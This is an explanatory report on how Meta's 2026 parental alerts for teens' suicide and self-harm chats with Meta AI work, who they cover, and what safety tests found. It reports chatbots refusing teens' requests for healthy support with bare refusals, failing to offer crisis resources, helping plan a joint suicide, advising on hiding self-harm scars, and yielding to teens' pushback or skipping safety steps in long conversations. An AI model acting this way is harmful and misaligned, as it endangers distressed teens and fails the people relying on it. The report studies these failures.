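# How Meta AI's parental alerts about teen suicide and self-harm conversations work

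## Meta AI, supervised teen accounts and the July 2026 launch

On 16 July 2026 Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, began alerting parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. These alerts go only to parents who supervise the teenager's Instagram account, and both parent and teenager have to agree to the supervision. The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta said that supervising parents elsewhere would get them by the end of the year.

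Meta described the process in its announcement that day, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*. When a teen writes something to Meta AI that suggests thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot points them to crisis helplines and encourages them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult. A separate AI classifier flags conversations that may warrant an alert, and a person then reviews them. If the reviewer sees signs of risk, or cannot tell what the teen meant, Meta alerts the supervising parent and offers expert advice on how to raise the subject.

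Meta gave no figures in the announcement for how often the classifier errs, how long a review takes or how many alerts it expected to send. Meta also said it was building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teen's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide, though this was not ready at launch. It had asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teen mental health to judge the chatbot's answers to hundreds of prompts. It also extended a stricter setting called Limited Content to Meta AI. When parents switch it on, the chatbot declines a wider range of requests.

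Larry Magid, who runs the online-safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, had pressed for the alerts and endorsed them in Meta's announcement. He believes teens have a right to privacy but parents need to know when a child may be in danger. The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026) reported more cautious reactions. Brendan Bouffard, an attorney at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the change a step in the right direction but said people should be sceptical of it. The clinical expert John Ackerman thought such alerts could become "lip service" unless they are easy for parents to use and lead to real action.

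### The chatbot, the accounts and the terms

Meta AI is a general-purpose chatbot that responds to typed or spoken messages. It generates replies with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Meta has built the chatbot into Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and also offers it as a separate app and through its AI glasses.

Meta also offers AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Until early 2026, teens could talk to a limited group of them. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, promised that parents would be able to block individual characters or switch off one-to-one chats with all of them, while Meta AI itself would stay available. In January 2026, before those controls had arrived, Meta announced that it would suspend teens' access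 to the characters worldwide while it developed a new version. Its help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* lists Meta AI as open to users under 18 and the characters as closed to them. The July alerts therefore concern Meta AI, which stayed open to teens when Meta withdrew the characters.

Meta automatically places users it believes are aged 13 to 17 in Teen Accounts, including some who gave an adult's age but whom its software flags as probably younger. Meta introduced these accounts on Instagram in 2024 and had extended them to every country where Instagram operates by June 2025, according to an update to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024). The accounts are private by default. According to Instagram's page for parents, other default settings restrict who can message or tag the teen, mute notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, and show a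 reminder to leave the app after an hour's use in a day. Users aged 13 to 15 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Those aged 16 and 17 can loosen them alone unless a parent supervises the account.

A parent or guardian doesn't have to do anything for a teen to have a Teen Account, but must take part in setting up supervision, which Meta defines as an optional set of tools and insights for supporting teens. Either side can propose supervision, but it starts only once the teen agrees. The teen can also end it, and Meta then notifies the parent immediately, according to Meta's *Support your teen with supervision*. During supervision, the parent can set time limits and see whom the teen has been chatting with, but can't read their messages. If a parent has never set up supervision, the teen still has a Teen Account and gets Meta AI's helpline suggestions, but Meta has no supervising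 parent to alert.

Supervising parents could already see the broad topics their teens discussed with the chatbot. Meta introduced "topic insights" in April in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). The feature shows a parent up to ten subjects that the teen has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days, and the teen can see the same list. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, so a parent who sees it cannot tell whether the teen asked about a sprained ankle or about despair. Meta said at the time that it wanted to go further on suicide and self-harm and was developing alerts to do so.

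Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without intending to die. Suicidal thoughts (suicidal ideation, in clinical terms) range from a passing wish not to be alive to a definite plan. The two often occur together, but some people hurt themselves to cope with distress, without wishing to die, and many people who think about suicide never act on the thought. Meta's chat alerts cover both, while the emergency contact it was building would apply only when there are signs that a person may be about to attempt suicide.

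### How many teens confide in chatbots

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 US teens aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. According to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, 64% had used an AI chatbot and more than one in four used one every day. More than half of the daily users used chatbots at least several times a day.

Most of this use is practical or for fun. According to Pew, 57% of teens had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. More personal uses were less common: 16% had held casual conversations with a chatbot, and 12% had gone to one for emotional support or advice. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) includes the 12% among its headline findings.

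A second national survey, by The Rithm Project, found a higher share, with 18% of American teens using AI for "personal and relational support". Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) includes this result alongside Pew's. The broader wording probably accounts for some of the gap, since it could easily include advice about a friendship or a first relationship.

Both surveys asked about AI in general, and emotional support includes help with loneliness, exam nerves or a quarrel at home, so neither percentage measures how many teens discuss suicide with Meta AI. A count of teens who seek support would also miss some of those the alerts are meant for, because a teen may mention self-harm during a conversation about something else. Still, the surveys show that confiding in a chatbot is common enough for a company with a very large teenage audience to expect such conversations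 regularly.

### The search alerts

Meta had applied the same idea to Instagram searches five months earlier. On 26 February 2026, it announced in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* that Instagram would notify supervising parents when a teen repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Instagram already blocked searches for terms clearly associated with either subject, showing no results and directing the person to helplines and local organisations instead. Parents would receive the new alert by email, text or WhatsApp, as well as in the app.

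Three types of search count towards an alert: phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases suggesting that the teen wants to hurt themselves, and plain terms such as "suicide". Meta set the threshold at "a few searches within a short period of time". It did not specify the number, as CBS News pointed out, or define the period. A teen could therefore make such a search without their parent receiving an alert.

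Meta explained the threshold as a compromise. It had analysed how people search on Instagram and consulted its Suicide and Self-Harm Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts. It reasoned that too many needless notices would make all of them less useful, but still chose to lean towards caution and accepted that some parents would receive notices when nothing was wrong. In July Meta justified the chat alerts in almost the same words, again calling its choice the right starting point and promising to monitor the results.

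Meta could not reuse the search trigger as easily for chats. A search is a short phrase, so software can compare it with a list of terms and count the matches, although Meta has not disclosed whether its system works that way. In a conversation, the meaning may depend on earlier messages, and a teen in serious trouble may never use a listed word. Meta wants the chat alerts to catch a clear reference to hurting oneself "even if that reference is subtle", so it built the classifier and added human review. It mentioned neither when it described the search alerts in February.

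Meta introduced the search alerts in stages. It first told supervising parents and their teens that the alerts were coming, then began sending them in the same four countries where the chat alerts would later start. On 14 May it said it would extend them to the European Union, Brazil and India the following week, and it later confirmed that rollout in a statement for India. By 13 August, five and a half months after the first announcement, the search alerts were available to supervising parents worldwide. In July, Meta had given itself about as long to expand the chat alerts from four countries to the rest of the world.

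Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reported on 29 October that Meta was extending its search alerts to Facebook. Broderick (2026), in *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches*, wrote on the same day that the alerts covered repeated searches on Facebook or Instagram. Five days earlier, Meta's guide to supervision still described the search alerts as an Instagram feature. The guide did not mention the chat alerts, which had launched more than three months before, although it has a question-and-answer section on Meta AI.

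### Reporting, trials and regulation

Meta developed both kinds of alert while journalists, courts and regulators were examining its treatment of minors. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had permitted its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Two weeks later The Washington Post described tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, in which Meta AI had coached teen test accounts on suicide and self-harm. Brunskill notes in *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts* that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September into how Meta and other chatbot providers assess and limit their products' effects on children. In October Mosseri and Wang announced the parental controls that Meta planned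 to start introducing in early 2026.

Meta's competitor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already announced parental controls with notifications in 2025, according to ABC News' report on the July launch, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

Two trials over harm to children were under way when Meta announced the search alerts, as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The one in Los Angeles concerned whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict and harm minors, according to TribLive's *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens ‘repeatedly’ search for terms* (2026). Mosseri appeared at that trial on 11 February, fifteen days before the announcement. The other, a child-safety case in New Mexico, ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta. By July Meta had lost both cases and was appealing.

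The verdicts cannot have prompted Meta to start building alerts for conversations with its AI, because it had already disclosed that work in February, while both trials were still running. The litigation and the previous summer's reporting may well have prompted it, though Meta's explanation in February was that teens were increasingly turning to AI for support.

Legislators had begun to regulate the same conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include referring users to crisis services. It does not require them to tell parents. It is unclear whether the law covers a general assistant such as Meta AI, because it defines companion chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations.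 Reports conflict on the status of Canada's legislation, Bill C-34. The Next Web wrote in July that Canada had tightened its rules on chatbots and minors, while The Canadian Press wrote the same month that legislation was still on its way.

In the week before the launch, the European Commission issued preliminary findings, which Meta could still contest, that Facebook and Instagram had failed to mitigate the risks of addictive design. Brunskill reported that the Commission also considered Meta's parental controls too difficult to use. Parents have to set up supervision through those controls before they can receive a chat alert, so any difficulty in doing so limits how many teens the alerts can protect.

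## Which teens and parents the alerts cover

Meta sends a parent a chat alert only if four conditions are met. Meta must treat the account as a teenager's, the parent must have linked their own account to it through supervision, the alerts must be available in the family's country, and the teen must be using Meta AI in a product that the alerts cover.

### Accounts that Meta treats as a teenager's

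Supervision is for teens aged 13 to 17, or 14 to 17 in some regions, according to Meta's help page. Meta uses the age it has on record or has estimated. If a 15-year-old signed up as a 19-year-old, Meta treats the account as an adult's until it notices the error, and under these rules a parent can't supervise it until then.

Meta tries to catch such accounts with software. According to a Meta statement for India, the software analyses whole profiles, including posts, comments, bios and captions, for clues such as birthday celebrations or mentions of a school grade. Meta was also adding photo and video analysis that estimates a person's general age from features such as height and bone structure. Meta says this isn't facial recognition because the software doesn't identify the person.

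Meta presented these methods largely as a way to find and remove the accounts of children too young for its apps. It gave no figures for how many older teens pass as adults or how often the software guesses wrong. The clues also depend on what a person shares, so the software probably has far fewer of them for a teen who rarely posts and uses Instagram mainly to read and chat.

A teen's second account may also go uncovered. In 2024 Instagram told families that a teen with several Instagram accounts had to set up or accept supervision on each one separately. One invitation can now cover profiles on several apps, but the parent still selects which profiles to include and is unlikely to include an account they don't know about.

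In Australia, the alerts apply only to users aged 16 and 17 with Teen Accounts, as Brunskill reported. The likely reason is the country's ban on social media for under-16s, which RTTNews' *Meta introduces alerts for parents on teen Instagram activity* mentions in connection with the search alerts. Meta did not give this explanation at launch, but it fits the age range, since the ban applies below 16 and supervision stops at 18. The alerts therefore do not cover an Australian 14-year-old who stays on Instagram by claiming to be an adult. If Meta detects the false age, the ban applies.

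### How a parent and a teen set up supervision

A parent starts setting up supervision in Family Center, Meta's site for its parental tools. According to Meta's *Set up supervision*, the parent taps "Get started", selects the teen's profiles and sends an invitation, or shares a link if the profiles don't appear. The teen opens the link and accepts or declines, and Meta notifies the parent of the answer. The invitation expires after seven days, but the parent can send another. If the teen sends the request instead, supervision starts when the parent accepts.

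The parent must be over 18 and needs a profile on only one of the supervised apps to supervise the teen on all of them. A parent can supervise more than one teen, with a limit of five accounts according to Meta's guide for parents, but each teen can have only one supervising parent. If the parents live apart, the one who doesn't supervise the teen would have to learn about an alert from the one who does.

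Meta's instructions include no requirement to prove that the adult is the teen's parent. Meta tells teens on its help page that their choice of supervisor matters because that person gains controls over their account and insight into what they do. Teens can also change who supervises them. A teen could therefore probably link an older sibling or a friend's parent, who would then receive any alert.

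A teen's incentive to agree to supervision depends partly on age. Under-16s gain a parent who can approve looser settings, and if the supervision request is declined, they can't change their safety settings until they turn 16. Teens aged 16 and 17 can otherwise loosen the settings themselves, so they give up some freedom by agreeing. In Australia, the alerts cover only 16- and 17-year-olds.

Either a parent or a teen can end supervision at any time, and Meta notifies the other. The procedure in Meta's *Remove supervision* is to log in to Family Center, choose the account and click "Remove Family Center". A teen who ends supervision has 24 hours to change their mind and can't link a different parent during that time. Afterwards, either side can send a new invitation.

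Meta also removes supervision automatically if a parent or teen blocks the other, and it notifies the person who was blocked. This appears to be a change, since families had to remove supervision before they could block each other under Instagram's 2024 instructions.

Under these rules, a teen can avoid a chat alert simply by ending supervision before talking to the chatbot. The parent would get a notice that supervision had ended, but Meta doesn't say the notice includes a reason. Some parents would ask about it at once, while others might assume the teen just wanted privacy, which would often be true.

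### Countries

By early December, about four weeks before Meta's deadline for extending the alerts beyond the four launch countries, there was no news of a worldwide launch.

Families elsewhere already have other parts of the system. Since April, supervising parents in Brazil have been able to see the topics their teens discuss with Meta AI, and Meta began rolling out the search alerts there in May. Unless Meta has extended the chat alerts to Brazil without announcing it, a parent there may be alerted when a teen repeatedly searches for "suicide" on Instagram, but not when the teen tells Meta AI about wanting to die.

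News of a "global" release can also refer to supervision in the separate Meta AI app, which is how MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) used the word in October. A parent can have supervision in that app but be in a country where the chat alerts haven't started.

### Apps and devices

Meta's launch announcement does not list the apps where a teen's conversation with Meta AI can trigger an alert. 9to5Mac's *Meta AI can now alert parents when their teens discuss self-harm* names Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon (Meta's virtual-reality platform). That list is plausible, because parents can supervise teens on all three.

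On 29 October, when Meta extended the search alerts to Facebook, Bell reported that the company would also notify parents about conversations with Meta AI. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) described the feature as spanning Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI. That description combines the search alerts and chat alerts, and "Meta AI" could mean the chatbot wherever it appears or the separate app of the same name.

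Teens can use the separate Meta AI app to talk to the chatbot without opening Instagram. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta began bringing supervision to the app on 5 October, almost three months after the chat alerts started. Topic insights and the Limited Content setting now work there. Meta lists the same two functions for the app and its website, and doesn't mention alerts. Conversations in the app probably could not lead to an alert in July, when parents had no supervision tools there, and it is unclear whether they can now.

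| Where the teen talks to Meta AI | Can a parent supervise? | Do chat alerts apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes | Yes, since the launch |
| Facebook | Yes | Yes, according to 9to5Mac and Scripps News |
| Meta Horizon | Yes | Yes, according to 9to5Mac |
| Messenger | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Meta AI app and website | Yes, since October 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Meta's AI glasses | Yes | Unconfirmed |
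| WhatsApp | Not on Meta's list of supervised apps | Probably not |
| Any product, without logging in | No | No |

WhatsApp also has Meta AI built in, but its only known role in the alerts is that Meta may use it to send parents search alerts. If a teen uses the chatbot without logging in, where Meta allows that, Meta has no account to link to a parent and so no parent to notify.

Supervising a teen on one app doesn't guarantee alerts from another. Meta tied the launch to Instagram supervision, so a parent who had linked only a teen's Facebook profile may not have qualified in July. Parents who want the alerts are safest including every profile in the invitation.

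### How many teens the alerts leave out

Meta's *Facebook and Messenger Teen Accounts* (2025) links to a Meta headline saying that "hundreds of millions" of teens are in Teen Accounts. The four launch countries have a little under 30 million residents of the eligible ages, based on rough population figures and counting only 16- and 17-year-olds in Australia. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, no more than about 15% of teens with Teen Accounts could have been covered at launch, even if every eligible teen in those countries had an account.

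The supervision requirement reduces that share further. In April 2026 Meta wrote that the number of US teens enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year, but it didn't give the number or percentage enrolled. The statement would be true if enrollment had risen from 5% to just over 10% of US teens, leaving almost 90% without a supervising parent, or from 20% to just over 40%, leaving almost 60%. The count may also include teens whose parents supervise them only on Facebook or in virtual reality.

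Even on the generous assumption that parents supervised half the eligible teens in the launch countries, the alerts would have covered at most about one in thirteen of the world's Teen Account holders in July. After a worldwide launch, coverage would depend largely on the share of teens under supervision.

None of this shows what share of at-risk teens the alerts cover, which could be higher or lower than the share of all teens. Parents who are already worried about a child may be more likely to set up supervision, which would raise coverage of at-risk teens. But the teen has to agree, and teens who are hiding self-harm or can't safely confide in their parents may refuse. Meta's enrolment figure doesn't show which effect is larger.

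### The objection that supervision burdens parents

Josh Golin, the executive director of Fairplay, objected to this dependence on parents when Meta announced the search alerts. *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta was "shifting the burden to parents" instead of fixing dangerous flaws in its algorithms and platforms. He argued that all children deserve protection, whether or not their parents have enrolled in supervision, and that a product that isn't safe for teens without a parent's intervention shouldn't be marketed to them. He also attributed the announcement's timing to the two trials then under way.

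Ortutay reports no direct reply from Meta. The article quotes the company's blog post, where Meta said it aimed to empower parents to step in when a teen's searches suggest a need for support. That explains why Meta thinks an alert is useful to a parent who receives one, but it doesn't answer Golin's point about children whose parents will never receive an alert.

The objection also applies to the chat alerts, because they depend on the same enrolment. Some of that dependence is unavoidable, since Meta can't alert a parent it has no connection to, and it would be hard to identify the right adult without involving the family. But Meta did not have to make supervision optional for every teen. On Meta Horizon, it sets up supervision automatically for parents who manage the profile of a child aged 10 to 12. It could, in principle, require a linked parent before a 13-year-old uses Meta AI. The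 alerts would then cover many more teens, but those teens would have less privacy, and teens with no parent willing or able to take part would be shut out. The requirement would also give teens another reason to lie about their age.

More broadly, Golin demands products that are safe without a parent's help. Meta's case that its products meet this demand rests on Teen Accounts' default settings and the chatbot's helpline suggestions, neither of which requires supervision. The safety of a teen with no supervising parent therefore depends heavily on how well the chatbot responds.

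## What Meta AI says to a teen who mentions suicide or self-harm

Meta AI's reply refers teens to crisis helplines and a trusted adult, whether or not Meta alerts a parent. For most teens, this reply was the only part of the system in place at launch. Meta's announcement doesn't include a sample, but Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), which assessed Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, describes such replies in more detail. When testers made an explicit statement such as "I'm thinking about killing myself", the chatbots generally expressed concern, gave the details of US crisis lines such as 988 and urged the tester to tell a trusted adult. In some cases they also offered to help the tester think about whom to contact.

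### The clinicians' review

More than 75 clinicians reviewed Meta AI's answers, judging whether they were appropriate for teens, what worked well and what Meta could improve. Meta said it was using their feedback to make the chatbot acknowledge a teen's feelings when it suggests helplines, and to keep it from ending the conversation too abruptly, as some of the reviewed answers presumably had. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) describes a similar aim and adds that the chatbot should encourage teens to contact emergency responders when appropriate.

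In Meta's announcement, Ji-yeon Lee, a psychologist licensed in the US and a professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in South Korea, praised the review's rigour. Lee said it covered the chatbot's immediate reply, the wider conversation, suitable follow-up and different levels of risk. Meta itself mentions only "responses to hundreds of prompts", so it is unclear how much of the review dealt with long conversations.

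Meta published no results from the review, such as the share of answers that the clinicians found appropriate or a comparison of answers from before and after the changes. Lee's favourable comment is about how Meta ran the review, not how good the replies are.

### The 13+ and Limited Content settings

Two content settings determine what else Meta AI will discuss with a teen. Meta puts every Teen Account in the 13+ setting by default, where the chatbot is supposed to give age-appropriate answers and decline sensitive requests. For example, Meta says the chatbot should steer a teen towards a safer topic if they ask for a sexual or romantic conversation or a recipe for an alcoholic drink.

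Supervising parents can instead choose the stricter Limited Content setting, which Meta announced in October 2025 for what teens see on Instagram. Meta hasn't listed the additional prompts that the chatbot declines in this setting, so it's unclear whether they include questions about sadness, loneliness or self-harm.

If they do, the stricter setting could prevent some alerts. Meta's detection system depends on what the teen writes, and teens often use less explicit language before they disclose what is wrong, according to Common Sense Media. A teen who asks a vague question about feeling worthless and gets a refusal may leave before writing anything that would justify an alert.

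This is an inference, and no study cited here has tested it on Meta AI. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* offers some indirect support, suggesting that adolescents may stop a conversation that doesn't feel genuine. But it analysed chatbots' answers and did not observe how teens reacted to them.

The effect could also be smaller, because the chatbot refuses only after the teen has sent the message, and Meta's detection system could still flag it. A teen who gets no help might also turn to a friend or parent, which is what Meta wants, but might equally try another company's chatbot, where Meta could detect nothing. Much would depend on how the refusal is worded, since one that acknowledges the teen's distress and offers a helpline leaves more room for a reply than a bare "I can't help with that".

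### Tests with teen accounts in 2025

Meta AI sometimes gave only a bare refusal in tests that The Washington Post described in August 2025. For Common Sense Media's report *Meta AI*, testers used accounts set to teen ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app to talk to Meta AI and to the AI characters that Meta has since closed to teens. The chatbots often answered requests for healthy support with "Sorry, I can't help", but they engaged with harmful ideas.

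The most serious failures concerned self-harm and suicide. Testers told Meta AI explicitly that they were hurting themselves, and it gave them no crisis resources. Common Sense Media (2025) also reported that Meta AI had helped plan a joint suicide. In that exchange, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1200*, the chatbot asked, "Do you want to do it together?" The entry notes that the evidence came from structured testing, not from confirmed harm to an identified user.

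Common Sense Media published examples without saying how many conversations it held or what share went wrong, so its assessment shows that these failures could happen to a teen, but not how often they did.

Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, testified about failure rates in Meta's internal tests as an expert witness in New Mexico's case against the company. According to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, his testimony showed that the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time. McCoy cited a 54.8% failure rate for suicide and self-harm prompts, from a report dated June 2025. Meta said it halted the product's release after those tests, so the figure may not describe the Meta AI that teens were using.

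Within a week of the August assessment, AP (2025) reported that Meta was changing how its chatbots responded to teens who asked about suicide or showed signs of distress. The chatbots would now refer teens to experts and avoid discussing self-harm with them directly, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

Common Sense Media's second assessment, which also covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, followed in November. Its researchers worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and tested Meta AI through teen accounts. The chatbot then ran on Llama 4, an earlier Meta language model. The researchers sent some isolated messages and also held longer conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually. Harrison Dupré, in *Fundamentally Unsafe*, put the total at thousands of queries. The assessment doesn't break down the queries by chatbot or give failure rates.

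All four chatbots had improved at answering explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. They did much worse in longer conversations, and Meta AI performed worst overall. It often went off topic, and it failed to offer crisis resources in scenarios where the assessors considered them essential.

One tester told Meta AI about sometimes throwing up after meals. The chatbot correctly mentioned disordered eating and said help was available, but when the tester blamed an upset stomach, it dropped the subject and suggested seeing a healthcare provider about that instead. Another tester described hearing the voices of God in shadows, and Meta AI asked follow-up questions and gave advice on protecting an invention. Neither conversation was about suicide, but the first shows how a single denial could make the chatbot abandon a justified concern.

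Meta objected that the test preceded "important updates to make AI safer for teens" (Education Week, 2025). A spokesperson said Meta had trained its AIs to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of suicide and self-harm with teens and to connect them with expert resources. This may be true of the newer version, but Meta's statement included no test results. It also doesn't explain why Meta AI did worse than the other three chatbots at the time.

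The assessors' advice differs from what Meta took from its own clinicians. When a chatbot detects a mental health concern, Common Sense Media wants it to give crisis resources, press the teen to contact a trusted adult, and then end the conversation or redirect it firmly. It objects to follow-up questions because they keep the teen talking to the chatbot. Meta, however, is trying to make its chatbot end such conversations less abruptly. A reply could partly follow both approaches by acknowledging the teen's feelings and then insisting on outside help, but specialists evidently disagree about how long the chatbot should keep talking.

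Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 chatbots on three scripted teen emergencies: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The ten general assistants recognised the need for further care in 90% of their conversations and referred the teen to a specific resource in 73%. The 15 companion chatbots, which offer simulated relationships, did so in 40% and 11%. The article's main text doesn't name the chatbots, so the results can't be tied to Meta AI. The gap between the two groups does suggest that closing the AI characters to teens removed the riskier kind of chatbot.

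### A 2026 test of Meta's newer model

Meta has since replaced Llama 4 with newer models, including Muse Spark, which it names in its account of how it tests the models that power Meta AI. *SAFE-Teen*, a study by Mock, Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, tested Muse Spark 1.3 along with other models.

Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teens aged 13 to 17, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. A separate AI model played the teen in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. Another AI model judged each transcript against 22 safety criteria. The study covered 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot configurations, including 3,656 with Muse Spark.

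The researchers ran every scenario with and without a "teen-aware prompt", a standing instruction that identifies the user as a teenager and directs the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and refer anyone in immediate danger to crisis help. They also ran Muse Spark at two levels of reasoning, which is the work the model does before it replies. The table gives Muse Spark's failure rates.

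| Risk area | Minimal reasoning, no teen prompt | Minimal reasoning, teen prompt | Extra-high reasoning, no teen prompt | Extra-high reasoning, teen prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute harm, including suicide and self-harm | 33.5% | 19.8% | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Medical and therapeutic limits | 29.1% | 10.1% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| Emotional dependence and romance | 70.2% | 8.9% | 56.2% | 3.2% |

With the teen prompt and extra-high reasoning, Muse Spark failed 7.5% of all applicable criteria, the lowest rate of any configuration in the study. A year earlier, in 2025, Common Sense Media ranked Meta AI last of four chatbots. The two studies used different methods, but the 2025 ranking probably doesn't reflect how Meta's current model performs.

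The researchers counted a scenario as a failure on a criterion if the chatbot failed that criterion in any version of the scenario, which is a strict way to count. "Acute harm" also includes abuse, violence, psychosis and eating disorders, so the 11.3% isn't a failure rate for suicide alone.

Mock and colleagues tested Muse Spark through Meta's interface for software developers, without a Teen Account, so their results don't show how often Meta AI itself fails. Meta AI may have extra filters and different instructions for teens, which could make its replies safer than these results suggest. It may also use less reasoning than the best configuration, which would make its replies worse. There appears to be no published test of Meta AI through teen accounts since the July launch.

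The automated judging adds some uncertainty. Ten clinicians checked the method on 30 conversations, with three rating each one. Their agreement with one another was only 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They found it hard, for example, to balance asking about risk against introducing worries the teen hadn't raised. Meta's 75 clinicians may have disagreed in the same way, which is another reason a summary of their ratings would be useful.

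Meta could run tests like this on a large scale. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. Meta gave no comparable results for its own chatbot when it launched the alerts.

### Indirect warning signs and long conversations

An explicit statement about suicide is easier for a chatbot to recognise than a hint, because a single message makes the danger clear. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with simulated teenagers in distress. All ten responded to explicit mentions of suicide, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity".

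The newer models that Mock and colleagues tested had similar trouble. Across all 18 configurations, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where they came up, and the teen-aware prompt didn't change that figure. For recent self-harm, the failure rate stayed close to 75% with the prompt. The self-harm criterion required the chatbot to check for injury and suicidal intent, so a reply with a helpline number could still fail. The study doesn't give separate figures for Muse Spark on these two criteria.

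In a long conversation, a teen's hints can be scattered across many messages. Common Sense Media gives an example from ChatGPT. When a tester wrote about cutting in a single message, the chatbot gave crisis lines and urged the tester to tell an adult. In a longer conversation, a tester mentioned scratching as a way to cope and later asked how to hide scars for swim team, and ChatGPT recommended products to cover them. The question about scars sounds cosmetic unless the chatbot connects it with the earlier message.

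A longer conversation also gives a teen more chances to persuade the chatbot to be less cautious. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to favour agreeable ones. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI companies handle the subject, this can lead a chatbot to validate statements it should question. The primer adds that OpenAI has found its safeguards weaken over many exchanges, and that Anthropic has acknowledged difficulty keeping long conversations safe.

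*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) measured the decline with simulated children who each asked five questions in one conversation. The quality of the answers often fell as the conversation went on, even for models that did well on single questions. Telling the model the child's age could improve its first answer, but didn't significantly reduce the largest later drop in quality. The tests covered child safety in general, and five questions is a short conversation.

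To isolate the effect of the teen's behaviour, Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then continued one copy with a teen who accepted the limit and another with a teen who pushed back. Without the teen-aware prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.8 percentage points for diagnosing a mental health condition and by 9.7 points for giving medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were still 9.9 and 7.7 points.

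The results were more encouraging when teens refused the chatbot's suggestion of outside help. Refusal raised the failure rate across all criteria from 19.9% to 23.7% without the prompt, but only from 12.7% to 12.9% with it. Good instructions can apparently prevent most of the increase in failures after a refusal, although the average may hide larger effects in particular situations.

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and the researchers examined this reasoning for nine models, none of them Meta's. When the reasoning identified a risk and included every required step, 14% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but left out some of the steps, 58% failed, and when it missed the risk, 66% failed.

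In a small share of cases, the chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but deliberately skipped or delayed a required step, almost always because the teen had already refused help. Meta AI could easily face the same situation, since it tells teens to talk to a parent or another trusted adult, and some will say they don't want to. Under the study's criteria, a chatbot talking to a teen in immediate danger of suicide should keep encouraging them to get help until they are safe.

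## How a conversation is flagged

Meta says reviewers check the conversations that its classifier flags, so a conversation the classifier misses would not lead to a chat alert, however serious it was. The teen's parent might therefore never hear about the conversation, even if Meta AI gave the distressed teen a good reply.

### What Meta has disclosed

Almost everything Meta has made public about the classifier is in a few sentences of its July announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*. Meta calls it a "dedicated AI system" that looks for signals developed with experts, and says it also consulted parents about which conversations should lead to an alert. The only example Meta gives is a clear but possibly "subtle" reference to hurting oneself, which presumably means the wording can be indirect as long as the meaning is clear. For instance, most adults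 would understand that a teen who writes "I won't be here for my birthday, and it's better that way" may be talking about suicide, even though the message doesn't use any word for it.

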